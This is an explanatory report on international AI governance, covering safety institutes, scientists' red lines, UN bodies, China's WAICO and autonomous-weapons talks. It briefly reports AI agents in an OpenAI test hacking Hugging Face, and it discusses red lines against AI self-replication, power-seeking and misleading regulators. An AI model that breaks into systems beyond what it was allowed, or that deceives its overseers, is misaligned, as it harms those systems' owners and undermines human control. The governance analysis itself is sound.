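Members soon began to drop the word "safety" from their names. Britain's body became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The technical work continued under the new names, including joint British and American tests of Kimi K3.

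China was not a founding member of the network and set up a separate body. At the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, laboratories and state research institutes. CSIS describes it as China's answer to calls for a national safety institute, but says it works somewhat differently. A coalition can represent China at conferences and publish research, but it is less clear whether it could exchange confidential test results with a foreign government or speak for Beijing about a dangerous model. Network members may also prefer to keep China out because much of what they now test is sensitive and they test Chinese models.

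### The scientists' reports and red lines

The *International AI Safety Report* began at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report, as the British government told Parliament. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, leads it. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024, along with the EU and the UN. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

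The report summarises research and does not recommend policies. Governments nominate experts to a panel that advises the writers, but nominating an expert does not commit a government to the conclusions. The experts disagree about some of the most important questions. In the first full edition, some considered a loss of human control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. A government can therefore accept the whole report and still choose either caution or speed. Even so, *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the second edition after supporting the first.

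The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more willing to make demands. These are private meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, who take part as individuals and not for their governments. Diplomats call this kind of contact "track two". The participants met first in England in October 2023 and then in Beijing in March 2024, where they proposed five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
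- No system should take actions to unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the conventions on biological or chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

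Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, as did prominent Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a developer could cross one before anyone misused the model. That makes them stricter than a ban on harmful use, but also harder to apply. Testers would have to show that a model lacks an ability, and if a test doesn't reveal the ability, they may just not have found the right way to bring it out. The words "substantially" and "unduly" would also need definitions.

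Since then, companies such as Zhipu and OpenAI have moved towards the first line by planning AI that improves itself. These plans do not necessarily cross it, because people could still approve each step, but their approval may mean very little if the AI does nearly all the work.

Later dialogues addressed enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for research on how to verify safety claims, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines that outsiders could check.

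The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025, is less demanding. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from the main American laboratories and from Chinese universities, met in Singapore during a large machine-learning conference. They divided the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems after deployment. They also identified areas of "mutual interest", in which competitors gain by sharing results, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents. It is easier to agree on what to study than on what to forbid, because no participant has to give anything up.

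### Which research rivals could safely share

Even shared research carries risks for the states involved. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined them in 2025. The 22 authors include Bengio, so the paper is not wholly independent of the talks described above. They asked four questions about each area of research: whether cooperation would speed up AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. Their answers for the four areas are roughly these:

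| Area | Speeds up AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable | Possible, through inspections or details of hardware | A hidden flaw could let a state cheat |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little, though states can bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Possible | Tampering, or misuse of shared chips |
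| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible, through ways of drawing out a model's full ability | Likely for tests of hacking skills | Possible in joint tests |

They conclude that verification methods and protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals. A verification method checks a claim one side has already made, such as how much compute it used to train a model, so it need not reveal anything else. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To reduce the risk of hidden flaws, they suggest that rivals develop the tools in public and pay people who find faults in them.

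Protocols, such as a common format for safety frameworks, are low-risk because they mostly record what every party already knows. For the same reason, they may not change what anyone does. Sharing evaluations is riskier but could be more useful. Every government would benefit from a good test for whether a model can help build a weapon, but writing one takes weapons expertise, and a rival could use the test to guide its own work. The paper does not measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, so it does not show whether a riskier exchange would be worth it.

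States have sometimes accepted such a trade. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the bombs. Some AI safety methods might be similarly safe to share, but others make models more useful as well as safer. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and commercially successful.

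American and Chinese scientists work together more than their governments do. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, though most of these papers have no foreign authors.

### Whether the science changed any government's position

The scientists' influence is clearest in the Seoul ministers' statement, a non-binding text issued two months after the Beijing dialogue. In it, 27 governments described much the same dangers in similar words, including deception and AI that copies itself "without explicit human approval". China raised similar concerns that September in its governance framework, which was also non-binding. Several of the Chinese participants in the dialogues advise their government, so they could have passed the ideas on. But AI companies and testers were using similar language by then, and the scientists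 may have been only one of several sources.

After Seoul, the summit declarations became less specific about severe risks even as the research accumulated, which suggests that evidence was not driving the summits. The first full safety report came out about a week before the Paris summit and the second shortly before New Delhi, but neither summit's declaration mentions either report. The change of government in Washington in January 2025, the hosts' wish for investment and the arrival of dozens of countries with little AI industry of their own explain this shift better than anything in the science.

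The UN has since created its own scientific panel on AI, the one institution scientists gained from the process. Their clearest effect on obligations has been in Europe, where Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. But the EU had already passed the underlying law, so the scientists were helping a willing government fill in the details. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet asked the participants in the dialogues to help turn the five red lines into detailed rules.

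## The United Nations and China's proposed AI organisation

No AI summit has brought the United States, China, Russia and North Korea together, but all four have a seat in the United Nations General Assembly, where none of them has a veto. The Assembly can recommend almost anything to its 193 members but can bind them only on internal matters such as the UN's budget. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, which the United States, China and Russia can each veto. Since 2024 the UN has set up two bodies to study and discuss AI, but it has not limited what any government may build.

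### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States proposed the Assembly's first general resolution on AI in March 2024, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The text promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a means of development and calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. China's resolution followed on 1 July, with American support. It covers training, infrastructure and access for developing countries. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Chinese diplomats can quote against American export controls.

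Both resolutions passed without a vote, and both leave out military AI. The Assembly has voted separately on autonomous weapons. The United States and China could support each other's resolutions largely because neither resolution required them to change anything.

The Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, came that September as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last moment to add a clause against UN interference in domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it, with North Korea voting alongside Russia, and then adopted the Pact, including the Compact, without a vote. In the Compact, states promised to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a regular dialogue about governing it. An advisory group under António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had recommended both. The group had also considered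 an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

States took another 11 months to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted on 26 August, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and restricted both to civilian matters.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Each year they write a report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may warn that a danger is growing but may not tell governments to cap training runs. No more than two members may share a nationality, so at most four of the 40 can be American or Chinese.

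Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly normally approves such lists without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States insisted on one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the list passed by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing it. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an agency report in The Republic. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, saying that the nominee had close links to state institutions and helped to manage a leading state bank.

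Six months earlier, the United States had allowed the founding resolution to pass without a vote, though it could have forced one then too. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, but the AI panel's terms don't include this step. Its experts are therefore freer to write what they think, but a government can more easily disown the result. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Funding is another weakness, because the Assembly told UN staff to support both bodies from existing resources and otherwise invited donations.

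Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet at the Dialogue each year for up to two days. The agenda covers safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open models and the gap between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The meeting produced the Panel's first report and the co-chairs' summary, neither of which creates any obligations. The Panel wrote its report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The summary's recurring themes were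 human rights, the protection of children, international cooperation, and unequal access to AI, skills and infrastructure.

Frontier risk got less attention in Geneva than at Bletchley. Guterres said that any future agreement must put safety first, but he stressed the safety of children. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Song Haitao, a member of the Panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, argued that developing countries lack the means to test models, audit their security and write standards. He recommended open-source AI to narrow the gap. That would suit Chinese companies, although many developing countries want open-source AI for their own reasons.

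The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have a harder task. They must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The new co-chairs were already drawing up a plan in November, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) advises them to build the consultations around the Panel's findings.

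Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that the review was the only point at which states could give them "more teeth". At recent rates of progress, developers could release several more generations of models before the review. Any member can propose a new Assembly resolution at any time, but it would be only a recommendation.

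### The General Assembly in September 2026

AI dominated the opening week of the Assembly's 81st session. On 21 September the Panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Over the summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway, along with the European Union, declared that AI must stay under human control. They called for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments, in place of self-regulation by companies, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. This goes further than anything in the summit declarations, but it did not create any binding oversight, and the 22 countries make up little over a tenth of the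 UN's members.

In his farewell address to world leaders on Tuesday, Guterres asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The French and Finnish presidents, Emmanuel Macron and Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common international legal framework. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Aguirre describes all this as a call to rein in a race to superintelligence. He runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, and his description is somewhat stronger than what the leaders asked for. "Responsible pacing" could mean a few weeks of extra testing, a cap on training runs, or something in between. Aguirre himself asked countries to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt recursive self-improvement.

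On Wednesday Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council, as did Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Altman said that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, that the world needed common standards and that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. A briefing does not bind the company or the Council. Between them, the three speakers asked for international cooperation, common ways of testing models and fuller disclosure of incidents.

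Oweke complained before the meeting that technology companies kept urging governments to act together on safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. Some do take part in the UN's less contentious work. Its telecommunications agency launched a commission in July with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission works mainly on trust, access and practical uses.

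China has supported a larger UN role for several years. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative backs talks within the UN about creating an international institution for AI. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China's representative asked the members to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". China has an interest in this forum because each state has one vote in the Assembly, and China usually negotiates there alongside the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Supporting the UN therefore requires few concessions from Beijing while the UN concentrates on access and development. A UN proposal to inspect Chinese data centres would be a better test of China's position.

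### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the most specific legal proposal of the week on Saturday 26 September. He told the Assembly that states should examine every possibility, including a "Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" under the UN. He did not present a draft, so the convention's contents can only be inferred from the rest of his speech.

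Balakrishnan wanted protection against loss of control over autonomous systems, against the use of AI to build biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and against widespread political and economic disruption. The safeguards he asked for were:

- rigorous testing before a model goes into use
- clear limits on what autonomous systems may do
- ways to intervene when a system misbehaves
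- human control over the gravest decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons

He also suggested an international institution to set common technical standards. His two models were the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates telephone and radio networks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The ITU mostly helps states make their equipment compatible, which nearly all of them want anyway. The IAEA sends inspectors to check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI body modelled on the ITU would be fairly easy to create but could not detect cheating.

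Balakrishnan did not ask for a pause, as he thought it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He compared safeguards to the brakes of a fast car and shared rules to traffic lights, which drivers in New York, Beijing and Moscow all understand the same way. The traffic-light comparison is imperfect because drivers stop at red lights partly to avoid a crash, whereas a government that skips safety tests might gain a lead over its rivals.

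The best-known framework convention is the UN climate treaty of 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. States have never agreed on voting rules for the climate talks, so they take nearly all decisions by consensus, and a few governments can hold up the rest. Unless the drafters of an AI convention settled its voting rules at the start, Russia could block its protocols. Five years between a convention and its first limits would also be far too long for AI. American membership looks unlikely under Trump, whose administration announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw the country from the 1992 treaty.

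A convention without the United States could still define terms, set up a secretariat and give other countries a common standard for imported AI. It would not restrain the companies that build most frontier models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, when he also launched China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Maxim Oreshkin, who had led the Russian delegation in New Delhi, signed for Russia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

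Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* puts WAICO's membership at 38 by mid-August. A list of the first 37 members in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Kenya, which also belongs to the Western-led network of AI safety institutes. The list does not include India, North Korea or any EU country. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, although the term does not usually cover Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which are among them.

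WAICO has a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, both based in Shanghai. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, lists WAICO's three priorities as building AI skills and widening access in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and helping the UN play a better role. None of these involves limits on frontier models.

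| | UN Scientific Panel | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Assembly resolution, 2025 | Assembly resolution, 2025 | Agreement between states, 2026 |
| Who takes part | 40 experts | Any UN member, companies and other groups | 38 member states by mid-August 2026 |
| Main product | Yearly report without recommendations | Co-chairs' summary | Training, joint projects and possibly standards |
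| American position | Voted against its members | Calls it overreach | Not a member |

WAICO complements the UN on paper. Its founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres went to Shanghai for the launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative. But WAICO is independent of the UN, as Caixin Global (2026) points out, and China founded and hosts it.

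*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) is a collection of comments published by CEIAS, a Central European research institute. In it, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO can matter without replacing the UN. He says it can train officials, set technical standards and make China's state-centred approach seem normal, and its members can then promote that approach in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS sees WAICO mostly as a grouping of AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, though she thinks it could also give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

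Blablová's description fits the evidence so far. China has promised 5,000 training places, some regional centres and a weather-warning system, and little is known about WAICO's funding. Caster's concern would become more serious if the council began to write standards. Members that run Chinese models on Chinese equipment would have practical reasons to adopt those standards, and 38 countries could then present the UN with a finished text. WAICO could lose much of its appeal if Beijing restricted foreign downloads of Chinese companies' best models. Chatham House notes that officials have discussed doing so.

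WAICO competes more directly with groups led by the United States. Seven countries founded Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI and its supply chains, in December 2025, and it now has 25 signatories. Another 35 countries signed an American AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026. The State Department then drafted a letter to warn those 35 against "duplicative initiatives", adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web reported that the draft did not name China or WAICO and that the department had still not sent it in mid-August. Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica and did not join WAICO, so its appeal for a UN convention is hard to dismiss as a Chinese project.

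### The American objection and the smaller states' case

Before the February vote, the American representative, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the way to flourish with AI was through "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not bureaucratic management. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 also says that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

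Trump rejected a global scheme, but his objection is to universal institutions and leaves room for deals with chosen governments. The United States agreed to an incident channel with China that same month.

The Panel may not make recommendations, so the charge that the UN wants to regulate AI does not fit it. The charge makes more sense as a worry about the review in 2027 and 2028, when other states could try to widen the mandate. The Americans also have a fair point about who would decide, since most of the Assembly's members have no frontier AI company and a majority could vote for limits that burden the United States and China far more than the majority. The argument about core missions is weaker, because a model that can break into banks or help to make a biological weapon is a matter of peace and security, which the Americans themselves regard as the UN's proper business.

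Smaller states argue for a UN role both to share the benefits of AI and to protect themselves from its harms. On benefits, Iraq in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026, each speaking for the Group of 77, asked for a fair part in shaping the rules, and Iraq also asked for help with skills and technology. The South Centre, a research body of developing countries, told the Geneva Dialogue that governments must back their existing promises with money and measurable progress (South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). On protection, Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, told the Assembly that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways no state can govern alone. A country can be harmed by a failure in a foreign laboratory that it has no power to inspect.

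The two arguments can lead to opposite policies. A government that mainly wants access will favour open models and fast, cheap releases, while one that mainly fears an accident may want the most capable models kept closed or never built. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests to Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting and reporting AI incidents. Both groups of states could support that, since it would spare each of them from building its own monitoring system.

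Smaller states have little direct power over frontier development. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments. But states control access to their own markets, and Aguirre wants them to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. The European Union is a large enough market for exclusion to hurt those companies. Singapore alone probably isn't, which gives it a reason to want a convention that many countries enforce together. Even a large group could not use market exclusion against open-weight models, because anyone can download them without the developer entering the market.

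## Negotiations on autonomous weapons and military AI

The UN's AI Panel and Dialogue are not allowed to deal with military AI. Governments have instead met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss weapons that choose their own targets, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary bombs, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. No other formal talks on AI among rival powers have lasted as long. Weapons that choose their own targets do not need advanced AI, but governments that wanted to limit advanced AI would also have to define what they forbid and check whether others comply.

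### How one state can block a text

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a state can add a sentence to a text only if the other 127 accept it. Any state can also refuse to approve the text until a sentence it opposes is removed, which favours the states that care least about reaching an agreement.

The same rule covers agendas. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the November 2026 conference, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will recorded that the parties' 2025 annual meeting shrank from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes.

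Deciding by consensus keeps the largest military powers in the negotiations, and it has sometimes produced bans. In 1995 the parties outlawed lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. But the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). When its talks on landmines, and later on cluster munitions, fell short, other governments negotiated separate treaties, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

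### Three years on a rolling text

In November 2023 the parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of national delegations, a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2024). The last phrase allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same document. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

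The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons for which a person sets the type of target beforehand. The draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensure that they could deactivate the weapon or that it would disable itself.

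The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. The report kept a definition of autonomous weapons and the need for human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covered only humanitarian law, whereas the draft had covered international law as a whole. That matters because police might one day use these weapons outside war, where human rights law sets much stricter limits on force.

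The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026): a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule would rule out attacks on objects such as a bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries troops but could be full of civilians by the time a drone finds it. That rule had appeared in earlier drafts but was dropped before the final session.

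After arguing for a decade over what an autonomous weapon is, the parties now had a definition that all of them accepted. So it may be a little harsh to say, as an article on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute does, that the report did little more than repeat existing humanitarian law.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference roughly every five years. Before the one that opened on 16 November, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

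Løvold reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". After an all-night session, the conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while activists accused the parties of putting the problem off for two years. The new mandate is a small step forward, since the group must now draft a whole instrument by a set date. But Russia gave up very little, because it can object again to any sentence in the draft, and then to the draft's legal status.

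The United States also opposed a mandate for a treaty, but Russia objected so firmly that it never became clear at the conference whether the United States would have blocked the mandate alone.

### The General Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so its votes show more clearly how isolated the opponents are. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. The resolution set up informal talks in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025.

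The next resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their text "with a view to future negotiation". The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, passed it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The committee vote a year earlier had been 161 to 3, and the United States and Israel now joined the three states that had voted against. Stop Killer Robots considered the text modest, so the change of government in Washington probably explains the American switch better than the wording does. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

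Voting for one of these resolutions does not commit a state to joining a treaty. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states that supported moving to negotiations.

### What Russia, the United States and China want

At a meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and argued that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He agreed that humans must control the weapons but wanted each state to choose how. He also called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where Russia has a veto, the best possible forum.

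The American delegate at the same meeting praised the agreed definition and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and specialist subgroups, to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. JURIST reports that in November the United States preferred voluntary norms. US rules do not ban autonomous weapons, but a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials for many new autonomous weapons.

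China's position sounds more favourable to a ban than it is. Since 2018 China has supported prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its working papers define the weapons it considers unacceptable by five features, all of which must be present:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
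- It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

A drone with an off switch would fall outside this definition. It is hard to see why any army would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China could accept a ban on such weapons without cancelling anything it is likely to build. China also joined the consensus on the group's much broader definition of September 2026. The group's report doesn't prohibit everything that fits the broader definition, so accepting that definition required no change in Chinese policy. China abstained when the General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023. At the September 2026 meeting, it supported further rules within the CCW and a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

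### The voluntary texts

Some governments have also tried to agree on principles for military AI in general, including software that analyses intelligence or plans operations. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the first summit and published a revised version that November. Neither the declaration nor the texts from the summits are binding.

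| Text | Governments that endorsed it | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

The Call to Action was short and general. Its organisers excluded Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. The Political Declaration is more practical. Its signatories intend to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test the systems thoroughly and keep the ability to switch them off. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that clause before other governments endorsed the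 text.

The Seoul blueprint also included a similar nuclear clause. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document. The clause alone probably doesn't explain China's decision, because Xi Jinping accepted much the same point in a statement with Joe Biden two months later.

In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. The United States refused to sign, which suggests that making a declaration non-binding is no longer enough to secure American support. Neither the United States nor China has ruled out dealing with the other directly, and Trump and Xi reached an understanding on AI in November 2026.

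### A drone with two settings

Nearly every government endorses human control in some form, but the phrase leaves much undecided. For example, a small attack drone with a camera and an onboard computer could have two modes that the pilot selects from a menu. In assisted mode, the pilot marks a particular tank and the drone follows it. In autonomous mode, an officer draws a box on a map and the drone attacks any tank it finds there within the next hour.

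The September 2026 definition would cover this drone in either mode. Before the group adopted the definition, in den Bosch said that it depends on what a system can do, whatever the system's purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. He also clarified an exception for a specific group of targets that people have selected, such as one formation of vehicles. The exception does not apply when the drone chooses freely among all objects of a certain type.

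This wording prevents a state from avoiding the label by advertising the drone as an assisted weapon. But the report mainly calls for human control and judgement over how states use autonomous weapons, so somebody still has to decide whether the officer with the map exercised enough. That depends on the size of the box, the time limit and who else is nearby, so an hour over a town is very different from an hour over empty sea. The term "context-appropriate" in the December draft allowed for such differences but didn't specify where the limit lies.

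Few militaries would accept a rule that a person must approve every shot. A sailor, for example, has only seconds to react to an incoming missile. Sari (2026) points out that the American Phalanx gun, which defends ships, and Israel's Harpy drone already attack without operator input during an engagement.

A person can also approve a strike with very little judgement. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had suggested for bombing in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts checked targets independently. Lavender would not count as an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the strikes. But if the officers' account is right, they exercised less judgement over each death than a ship's crew does when it switches on a missile defence gun in the open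 sea.

Inspection is even harder. An inspector would have to examine the drone's software to find out what the drone can do, and its owner could install a different version the next day. Turkey stated for the record in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The inspector would also need records from the state under suspicion to find out which mode an operator used in a particular attack, because the drone destroys itself on impact.

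Monitoring a drone's radio signals would not show whether it is operating autonomously either, because jamming can also cut off an assisted drone. Satellites made it possible to verify the 1972 missile limits, but they cannot detect a drone's software settings. A treaty could require tamper-resistant logs, though a government at war would have strong reasons to withhold them.

### Why strong military powers avoid binding rules

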